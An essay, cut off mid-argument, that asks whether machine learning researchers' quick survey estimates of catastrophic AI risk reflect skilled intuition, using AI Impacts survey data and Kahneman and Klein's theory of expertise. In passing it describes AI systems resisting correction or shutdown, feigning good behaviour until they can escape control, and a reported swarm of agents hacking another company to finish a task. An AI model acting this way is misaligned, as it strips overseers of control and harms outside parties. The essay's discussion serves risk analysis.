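# Do machine learning researchers' quick judgments about catastrophic AI risk count as expert intuition?

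## The question, and the surveys that raise it

Machine learning researchers build and test programs that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which is what most people now mean by "artificial intelligence". Journalists, officials and campaigners often ask these researchers how dangerous AI could become, because the researchers know how the systems work. The gravest danger they are asked about is catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm of comparable scale and permanence. Survey teams have asked several thousand researchers about this risk since 2016, and the resulting percentages regularly appear in headlines, though many of the researchers who answer have never studied the subject.

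Suppose a researcher who trains language models takes a survey in October 2023. Near the end, she is asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. She has read nothing on the subject and answers 5% within seconds. A colleague who thinks the question is silly answers 0%, and another who has spent the week reading alarming news answers 30%. What are these three numbers evidence of?

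The researchers are invented, but the question comes from a real survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces it from that survey, in which 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The speed is also realistic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, estimates that it takes about 15 minutes, and respondents also had to estimate when AI would reach several milestones in that time. That left them little time to reason about extinction, unless they had already done so before the survey.

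A snap judgment is an answer that comes to mind at once, without the person having worked through the arguments. The 0, the 5 and the 30 are all snap judgments. A considered judgment is one a person gives after working through the main arguments and objections, even if she did so years ago and now answers in two seconds. An unengaged respondent is a researcher who gives an opinion on the risk but has thought or read little about it, so she can give little more than a snap judgment.

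### True, skilled, or evidence

People who argue about such answers tend to mix up three questions. One is whether the danger is about as large as the researcher says, which nobody can check at present.

Another question is whether the judgment is skilled, that is, whether it came from a process that tends to get such things right. A doctor who tells every patient with a headache that it is nothing serious will be right nearly every time, but this takes no skill. Skilled intuition is a snap judgment that is reliable because the person making it recognises patterns learned from experience. Psychologists tie it to a regular environment and to practice in that environment with quick, clear feedback.

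Another question is whether someone who hears the answer should change her mind, and by how much. That depends on whether researchers would answer differently if the risk were large than if it were negligible. If they would type 5 either way, their answer is evidence only about researchers, not about AI.

A quick judgment about AI risk can be true or informative without being skilled. A researcher's dismissal of the risk may be true even if she was only reacting to a resemblance to science fiction. An unskilled guess may still be weak evidence, since ten years of watching models fail in odd ways could push her estimate up or down without her being able to say why. Showing that she has read nothing on the subject therefore doesn't prove her wrong. Her excellent papers don't establish that her guess about extinction draws on the same ability, either. These points apply equally to estimates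 of 30 percent and 0 percent.

### The argument for concern, and the quick replies

The core argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that plan and act better than people do at nearly everything. Nobody knows how to specify all that people care about, so a system may come out of training with a goal that only approximates what its developers wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this worry as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Certain steps help to reach the goal whatever it is, such as gaining money, computing power and influence, and staying switched on. This overlap in the means to very different goals is called instrumental convergence. Preventing anyone from altering the goal is another such step, so a capable system with a wrongly set goal would have reason to resist correction, and perhaps to behave well until correction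 no longer worked. If a powerful enough system did this, people could permanently lose control of their future, or die.

Researchers find some steps of the argument harder to accept than others. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, showed some of their respondents a summary of Russell's argument, and 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The same survey asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below even odds for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Much of the disagreement among people who engage with the argument is about that step.

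People who have not engaged with the argument for catastrophic AI risk usually have a short reply to it. The most common is probably "We can turn it off," but instrumental convergence gives a system reason to avoid being turned off. To succeed, the reply needs grounds for thinking that a capable system could not copy itself elsewhere, conceal the fault, or become too useful for anyone to stop. Such grounds may exist, but the reply does not give them.

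The reply that AI "is only a tool" fits a calculator better than it fits an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The Los Angeles Times's *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that approach suppliers and negotiate contracts, and a swarm of 700 agents at OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Those agents did something harmful in pursuit of a task, but this falls some way short of seizing power, so the episode weakens the reply more than it supports the full argument.

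The objection that advanced AI is too far away to worry about relies on a forecast that many researchers no longer share, judging by the dates they give in surveys. Even if advanced AI is far away, we can't judge whether precautions can wait without estimating how long they take.

People who quickly agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk skip the same steps. Someone who says "Anything smarter than us will obviously take over" assumes that greater intelligence would bring enough power to do so, which is the point that most needs an argument. Someone who says "the famous scientists are worried, so it must be serious" is relying on the scientists' worry without assessing the risk.

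Considered objections are more specific than "we can turn it off." In Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, disputes the scenario in which an AI system wipes people out with an engineered virus. He says that getting the sequence, the temperature or the order of assembly wrong can ruin the result. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading voice warning of AI risk, suggests in the same article that an AI could do the work in an automated laboratory. Either man may be mistaken, but each names a step that the other can dispute.

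### The AI Impacts surveys

A count of opinion is a survey figure, tally or list of names offered as evidence of what experts believe. The most cited one on catastrophic risk is probably the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times. The first edition, in 2016, had 352 respondents and the second, in 2022, had 738. Both went to authors who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added four publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 authors, of whom 2,778, or 15%, took part.

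The people who answer any such survey may be mainly those who already worry about the topic. To limit this, the team kept the invitation vague (in 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress"), paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* nevertheless argued that the 2023 results may have been skewed towards alarm. Grace grants that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. But she thinks they are a small fraction of the total, and the median stays at 5% when she counts only people who had thought little about the subject.

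Several questions turn on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 nearly everyone had to suppose that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions about extinction, which the team assigned at random. The results, as Grace and colleagues report them, were these:

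| What the respondent had to estimate (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

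Respondents gave higher estimates for extinction from AI that people cannot control than for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first event is narrower. This is weak evidence that a question's wording affects the answers.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023), while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

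The forecast dates for HLMI changed much more. Respondents as a group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first edition, by 2060 in the second and by 2047 in the third.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth edition of the survey. The team collected answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042. On the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%, double the 2023 figure. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%,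 and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median probably did not reflect a sharp change of mind. People asked for a probability like this favour round numbers, so the median tends to be 5% or 10% and is seldom in between. If one pools the three versions from 2023 in the same way, about 47% of researchers had already answered 10% or more. An increase of about four percentage points brought that share above half, which moved the median from 5% to 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, had been 16.2% in 2023.

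The new figures have other limitations. The answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published, a long time in this field. The survey team also thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it uses to find respondents.

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and write that they may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape how AI develops. They also consider AI researchers to be among the people best placed to make educated guesses. The two statements are compatible, but the respondents' authority depends largely on how much of a researcher's knowledge informs a guess she makes in ten seconds.

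### How both sides cite the counts

Newspapers rarely include the caveat. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the midpoint of widely scattered answers as a joint claim by researchers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, from September 2026, gives two 10% figures close together. One is AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. The other, from more than 270 experts, is the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A $100 billion loss would be very bad, but far less severe than extinction.

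A list of signatories also provides a count. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, warns of a "real risk" that AI capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing development. Signing it did not commit anyone to a probability of catastrophe.

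Sceptics can also point to surveys. As early as 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 64% of 327 respondents rejected the claim that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Sceptics can even quote the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 55% of those asked said concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

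These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the same researcher can put extinction at 5%, worry far more about disinformation, and believe that the public badly misunderstands the technology. The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% before it began, though to a slightly different question. Every headline figure also gives unengaged respondents the same weight as specialists, although only about one in ten of the 2023 respondents reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

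Grace claims less for the surveys than the headlines do. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. This argument does not require respondents to have any skill, because it uses their answers only as evidence of what they believe. Anyone who reads the same 5% as an estimate of the danger, or a colleague's 0 as grounds for ignoring it, must assume that researchers' experience has taught them something about catastrophes that none of them has observed.

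## The theory of when expert intuition is reliable

For decades, psychologists who studied professional judgment formed two very different impressions of it. Some watched experienced people make fast, excellent decisions that they could not explain. Others found that simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as professionals did. Gary Klein belongs to the first group, and Daniel Kahneman belonged to the second. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out the resulting theory. An outsider can use the theory to assess a professional's quick judgment without knowing whether the judgment is correct, so it is useful for questions whose answers nobody can check yet.

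### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work and grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which take strong players about a decade to learn. They also showed players a position briefly and asked them to recall it. Masters did better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random (recounted in Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015).

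In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews. Most commanders thought of only one option under time pressure, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander would recognise the type of fire, think of a response and imagine how it would play out. He gave the order if the response seemed likely to work and adjusted it if not. He turned to another idea only when he couldn't fix the first. So even in this famous example of successful intuition, the commander checked his first idea before acting on it.

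Another team studied nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers questioned them in detail about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. The nurses' initial inability to explain their judgments was not evidence that those judgments were unreliable.

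Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, is more skeptical of experts. One of its founding texts is a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later study by Lewis Goldberg suggests why. Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used only information that its clinician also had, so its advantage must have come from always giving the same answer for the same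 test results.

As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each one and could predict how they would perform in training and combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates he assessed. Kahneman named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

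### Recognition, and the two conditions for it

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's account of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this account, the nurse who senses an infection is doing the same kind of thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired, or a child who sees that an animal is a dog.

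If skilled intuition is recognition, there has to be something to recognise. The theory's first condition is therefore a high-validity environment, where observable cues are stably related to what happens next. A burning building very probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse, even if nobody has written them down. There is probably no public information showing that a stock is about to rise, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they bet better than beginners and the difference shows over time.

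The second condition is that the person has had enough opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, predict tomorrow's rain, find out within a day whether they were right, and do this for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. The amount of practice needed varies widely. Estimates for chess masters go as high as 10,000 hours, whereas a child can learn to tell dogs from cats from far fewer than thousands of examples.

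A person can meet one condition without the other. Firefighters work in a fairly regular environment, but a crew that enters a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. Stockbrokers get plenty of practice and see prices every day, but there is almost nothing to learn about which stock will do best.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings in which feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, illustrate the problem with a story by the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a New York hospital physician in the early twentieth century. The physician was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages by feeling patients' tongues. Nearly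 all the patients he picked out came down with the disease, which seemed to confirm his skill, but he was infecting them himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

Most wicked environments are less dramatic. A manager learns how the people she hires perform, but never how the applicants she rejected would have performed. If most applicants are satisfactory, she could use a worthless criterion for her whole career and still see mostly satisfactory employees, so years of experience would make her more confident without making her better at hiring.

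### Professions that develop skill

In *Competence in experts*, James Shanteau (1992) argued that two groups of researchers had formed very different impressions of experts because they had studied different professions. Psychologists interested in flawed decisions mostly looked at people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those interested in how experts think looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter does not change.

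In the research that he reviewed, Shanteau found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Intelligence and education clearly don't separate these lists, since psychiatrists have plenty of both. Shanteau looked instead at the tasks:

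| Features of tasks where experts do well | Features of tasks where they do poorly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| Decisions are about things | Decisions are about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on it |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
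| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The features on the left tend to go together, and a field can acquire them over time. Early metalworkers, for example, had few reliable measurements and little theory, but their successors have both. So a field that scores low on these features now may still develop expertise later.

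Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well but not at judging whether its stock is cheap, because other skilled analysts have already pushed the price to match what they all know. Rob Johnston's essay *Reducing Analytic Error* describes a similar split among intelligence analysts, who recognise patterns better than novices but make unreliable forecasts. For this reason, *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) argues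 that researchers should assess experts task by task.

Fractionated expertise makes people overconfident because neither they nor observers can easily see where their skill ends. A psychotherapist gets good at predicting whether a remark will upset her patient because she sees the reaction within the hour. When she predicts how the patient will be in ten years, the feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous, if it comes at all. She knows the patient equally well in both cases, so the long-term prediction may feel just as well founded. Klein has found that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists are less prone to this. They typically resist requests for judgments outside their own area, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences when they are wrong.

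### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuitions don't feel different from unskilled ones. People can't tell from an intuition itself where it came from. Their confidence depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and even thin information can be coherent. If five newspapers repeat one unreliable report, for example, a reader gets a very coherent picture from a single bad source. Larrick and Feiler note that when people say they are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time.

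An answer usually comes to mind even when no skilled answer is available. One way this happens is attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing the switch. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, who is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at the age of four. Asked for her grade average, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as reading at four. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade.

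But early reading is a weak predictor of university grades. The standard way to predict Julie's grades is to multiply how far her reading was above average by the correlation between reading and grades. Suppose she was two standard deviations above the average reader of her age (roughly the top 2%) and the correlation is 0.2. Then the best guess is that her grades are only 0.4 standard deviations above average, or around the top third. The intuitive answer is that her grades are also in the top 2%.

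Being clever does not reliably prevent this sort of mistake. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. In research by the psychologist Shane Frederick, about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, and up to 90% did so at less selective ones. Many students didn't check their answer, though all of them could have done the sum.

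Someone who has to say quickly how likely AI is to cause human extinction could easily make a similar substitution. She might judge how much the idea resembles science fiction, or how worried her most impressive colleague seems, and report the result as a probability. These substitutes would push her answer in opposite directions, and she couldn't tell by introspection that she had used either.

### Is long-range forecasting hopeless?

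Kahneman and Klein say that, to a good approximation, long-term political forecasts take place in a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. If they are right, no amount of experience could make anyone's intuition about distant political events reliable. Their main evidence is research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and published the results in 2005. On their reading, highly educated and experienced experts did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and they infer that the task is impossible. They also ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would surely have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody can specify.

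I don't think the inference is safe, and neither does Tetlock.

Experts can fail to beat newspaper readers because no knowledge would help them predict the outcome, or because newspapers already contain most of what helps. How skilled experts appear also depends on whom they are compared with. *Expert Political Judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's 2005 findings, reports that the experts barely did better than they would have by giving each of three outcomes a 33% chance, but that they beat Berkeley undergraduates.

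The 2005 research also dealt mainly with events one to five years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, point out that it held no direct evidence about whether forecasting further ahead is futile. The experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields and, on some topics, a simple extrapolation from past rates, but Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular summary that they were no better than chimps throwing darts.

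The evidence of skill is much better at short range. Tetlock co-created the Good Judgment Project, which entered teams of forecasters in a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Most questions closed within about a year. In its summary of a talk by Tetlock, the Long Now Foundation calls some participants "spectacularly good" and says people can learn their skills.

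However, this success gives little support to snap judgments, because the skill measured in the tournament was mostly skill at considered judgment. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics than the rest, and they benefited from probability training and from working in teams. They also spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts.

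The evidence on longer-range forecasts is thin but not wholly negative. The 2024 study used forecasts from 1988 and 1997, covering the following 5, 10 and 25 years, about two things that change slowly: which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes. So at least one long-range political question seems to have offered cues that experts could use, and "zero validity" is too strong a description of the whole field.

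Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, crude measures of expertise and a schedule that left forecasters little time to deliberate. The specialists' advantage despite that schedule suggests that fairly quick answers can contain some real knowledge. But a single event can make a record of forecasts about rare disasters look good or bad. The specialists' advantage grew when the team rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

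A forecaster who understands a long-run risk may still give the wrong probability for it. If the chance of nuclear war is *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, but averaging the yearly risks gives 1% and adding them gives 100%. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people often form an impression of how dangerous a country is and then convert it into a probability. That impression stays much the same whether the question covers five years or twenty-five, so the probability may barely change.

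Few old forecasts can be used to test how far ahead forecasting skill extends. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to score, and that forecasters rarely gave numerical confidence levels. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of whether good general forecasters outperform specialists, also reports being heavily limited by a lack of data. So far, the evidence for forecasting skill is strong up to about a year ahead and mixed at one to five years. At 10 to 25 years, it comes largely from forecasts about nuclear proliferation.

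### Quick judgments that rest on a theory

The two conditions apply to recognition, but some reliable quick judgments don't depend on having seen similar cases. Suppose an inventor shows a physicist a drawing of a wheel with hinged weights and claims that it will turn forever and drive a mill. She will reject the claim at once. She may never have watched such a machine fail, let alone practised on hundreds of them with rapid feedback, but her confidence is justified because the machine would violate the conservation of energy. After a full turn each weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has added no energy overall, while friction and the mill have taken some away. She can know this without working out which part of the design is supposed to keep the wheel turning.

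Recognition still plays some part. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which expert physicists approached problems through the underlying principles, while novices looked at surface features such as whether there was an inclined plane. Our physicist recognises that the drawing shows a machine that gives out energy without taking any in. But her verdict is reliable because of the principle, which she did not have to establish herself. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. A medical student, for example, can rely on thousands of past studies instead of discovering every treatment by trial and error.

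A person can justify a quick verdict this way only if their theory has survived serious tests in conditions like those of the case at hand. Wide acceptance isn't enough. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries. The financial industry used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how the risks of different investments were related. The formula was elegant and popular, but it didn't account for how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell. A banker who used it to dismiss that danger was reasoning from a theory, but the theory didn't hold in those conditions.

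The case also has to meet the theory's assumptions. Some clocks run for years without anyone winding them, because small changes in air temperature or pressure wind them. A physicist who dismissed such a clock as a fraud would be applying a sound law about machines with no outside source of energy to a clock that has one.

Finally, the person has to be able to apply the theory correctly, a skill physicists acquire by practicing on problems with known answers. A good check is to ask for the reasoning, which a physicist can give in a minute and a colleague can examine for mistakes. The neonatal nurses could not explain their reasoning at first, but they had long experience with sick infants, and blood tests later showed whether they were right. Someone who can offer neither a relevant track record nor an argument from a tested theory has given others no reason to treat her quick judgment as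 skilled. This applies both to a researcher who dismisses catastrophic AI risk because AI "is only a tool" and to one who accepts it because a greater intelligence is bound to win.

### Sensing that something is wrong

Experts can sometimes sense that a case is unlike any they have seen. Klein points to physicians who sense that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and then deliberately search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a sign of genuine expertise. They also hold that experts can't tell their good intuitions from their bad ones, but that is a different task. A physician notices an anomaly by comparing the patient with patterns she knows well. To sort her intuitions, she would have to know where each one came from, and people generally don't.

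A sense of anomaly is a good reason to look more closely, but it can't settle what is going on. If the case matches nothing in the physician's memory, she can't draw a diagnosis from memory. She may still be right to act before she has one. A fire commander who feels that a fire is behaving strangely might pull his crew out immediately, because retreating needlessly would do much less harm than staying on a floor that collapses. That decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so he can make it without knowing what is wrong with the fire.

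An expert who feels that something is wrong with an argument has a reason to look for the bad step, but she has not found one yet. Her unease might come from a real gap in the reasoning or from the strangeness of the conclusion. Unprecedented events tend to seem strange beforehand whether or not they are going to happen. Likewise, an expert who concludes that disaster is coming because a system's behaviour unsettles her has not checked whether her unease reflects a real danger.

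Klein is more optimistic about intuition than Kahneman, but he told McKinsey Quarterly that people should treat a gut feeling as an important data point and deliberately evaluate whether it makes sense before acting on it. In the same interview, Kahneman said he trusts intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so.

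## How machine learning work fares against the conditions

A researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI depends on what training methods can achieve, how fast capabilities will grow, what goals the resulting systems will have, how companies and governments will respond, and whether people could recover from a failure. Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, so her experience probably doesn't help equally with all of these questions. The table gives a rough assessment of what a working researcher could have learned about each one.

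| Part of the judgment | Cues she can observe | Past cases to learn from | Delay before feedback | Clarity of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a training method will work | Many: small trial runs, error curves, published results | Hundreds or thousands | Hours to months | Good: a score goes up or down |
| Which capabilities arrive within two years | Some: trends in test scores, computing power and spending | About 13, if she makes a forecast every year for fifteen years | Two years | Fair, if the forecast names a test in advance |
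| When HLMI arrives | Weak: the same trends, extended far beyond the data | About five ten-year forecasts, and no arrivals | A decade or more | Poor: people disagree about what would count |
| Whether trained systems pursue unintended goals | Some, and increasing: behavioural tests, monitoring, signals inside the model | Many in current systems, none in systems beyond human control | Days to months | Mixed: results depend on the test, and people dispute the causes |
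| Whether developers and governments notice and correct this | Some: how they handled earlier incidents | A few dozen public incidents | Weeks to years | Poor: nobody can count the faults that nobody noticed |
| Whether a failure becomes irreversible | Indirect: comparisons with other disasters | None | Until it is too late to use | None |

Only the first row comes close to meeting both conditions for skilled intuition.

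### Predicting experiments

Even in that row, researchers' intuition is weaker than one might expect. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text, to predict which of two ideas from recent papers in their own specialities would do better on a set of standard tests. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, so they had time to think. Five people voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Wen and colleagues then used the same answers to identify the most accurate person on each topic, and these people were right 60% of the time.

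The researchers did not agree much with each other, either. On average they matched their group's majority on 75% of the pairs, but five people choosing at random would match their majority about 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could easily be 55% or 60%. The pairs also came from published papers, so the sample probably left out most of the ideas that an experienced researcher would reject at a glance, and much of a researcher's skill may lie in rejecting them. But the descriptions contained cues that the researchers missed. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Mathematical complexity often misled the researchers but not the model. This result fits Kahneman and Klein's view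 that statistical methods beat people where cues are weak.

Small changes to an existing program seem easier to predict. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models how 288 such changes would affect the program's score. The best model got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49). No humans took part, and half of the changes were meant to worsen the score, which may have made the direction easier to guess. Still, the result suggests this part of the environment is fairly regular, though how regular depends on the task. The same model's R² was 0.94 for programs that detect toxic comments and 0.39 for programs that identify dog breeds.

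Good researchers also learn when to distrust a result. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) hired 24 experts to choose a series of experiments on machine learning problems while an AI system did the programming. In the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the expert first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. This is real expertise, but it relies on measurement rather than intuition. Kahneman's first study with the psychologist Amos Tversky, in 1969, showed that even experts' statistical intuition can be poor. According to Kahneman and Klein, the participants were sophisticated statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, but they chose sample sizes poorly when they relied on intuition.

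The problems in *TasteVal* had a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. Jaffe and Sherburn note that research at the leading companies rarely offers such a clean measure. When they hid the scoring method from two AI models on four of the problems, the models became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The first row is therefore mixed, because feedback is excellent for small adjustments but gets worse as the research question gets bigger.

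### What a career can teach

A researcher who looks at five experiment results a week, fifty weeks a year, would see 2,500 outcomes in ten years. That is a lot of practice, but mostly at judging single experiments. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the researcher Chris Olah points out that testing whether a research idea was good often takes months, so people get feedback on their choice of ideas only a few times a year. At three times a year, the researcher in this example would get such feedback about 30 times in ten years.

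Now suppose she also writes down, every year for fifteen years, what AI will be able to do ten years later. She waits ten years for her first result, and only about five of the forecasts come due within the fifteen. Those five cover overlapping decades, so a single surprise, such as a much better training method, could make them all wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could acquire an intuition this way. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses Shanteau's list of task features to argue that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is poorly suited to expert skill.

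No machine learning researcher has observed a global AI catastrophe. Rare outcomes are hard to learn about even when they do occur. Loan officers see some defaults, but Kahneman and Klein still count spotting the few bank loans that will default as a low-validity task because defaults are rare.

Could her skill with training methods still make her overall estimate reliable? It would help a great deal if the other parts were nearly certain already, but they are not. Consider one route to catastrophe and split it into four factors, each of which assumes the ones before it:

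- *p*₁: developers build a system capable enough to escape human control;
- *p*₂: the system pursues goals they did not intend;
- *p*₃: developers and governments fail to correct this in time;
- *p*₄: the failure becomes permanent and global.

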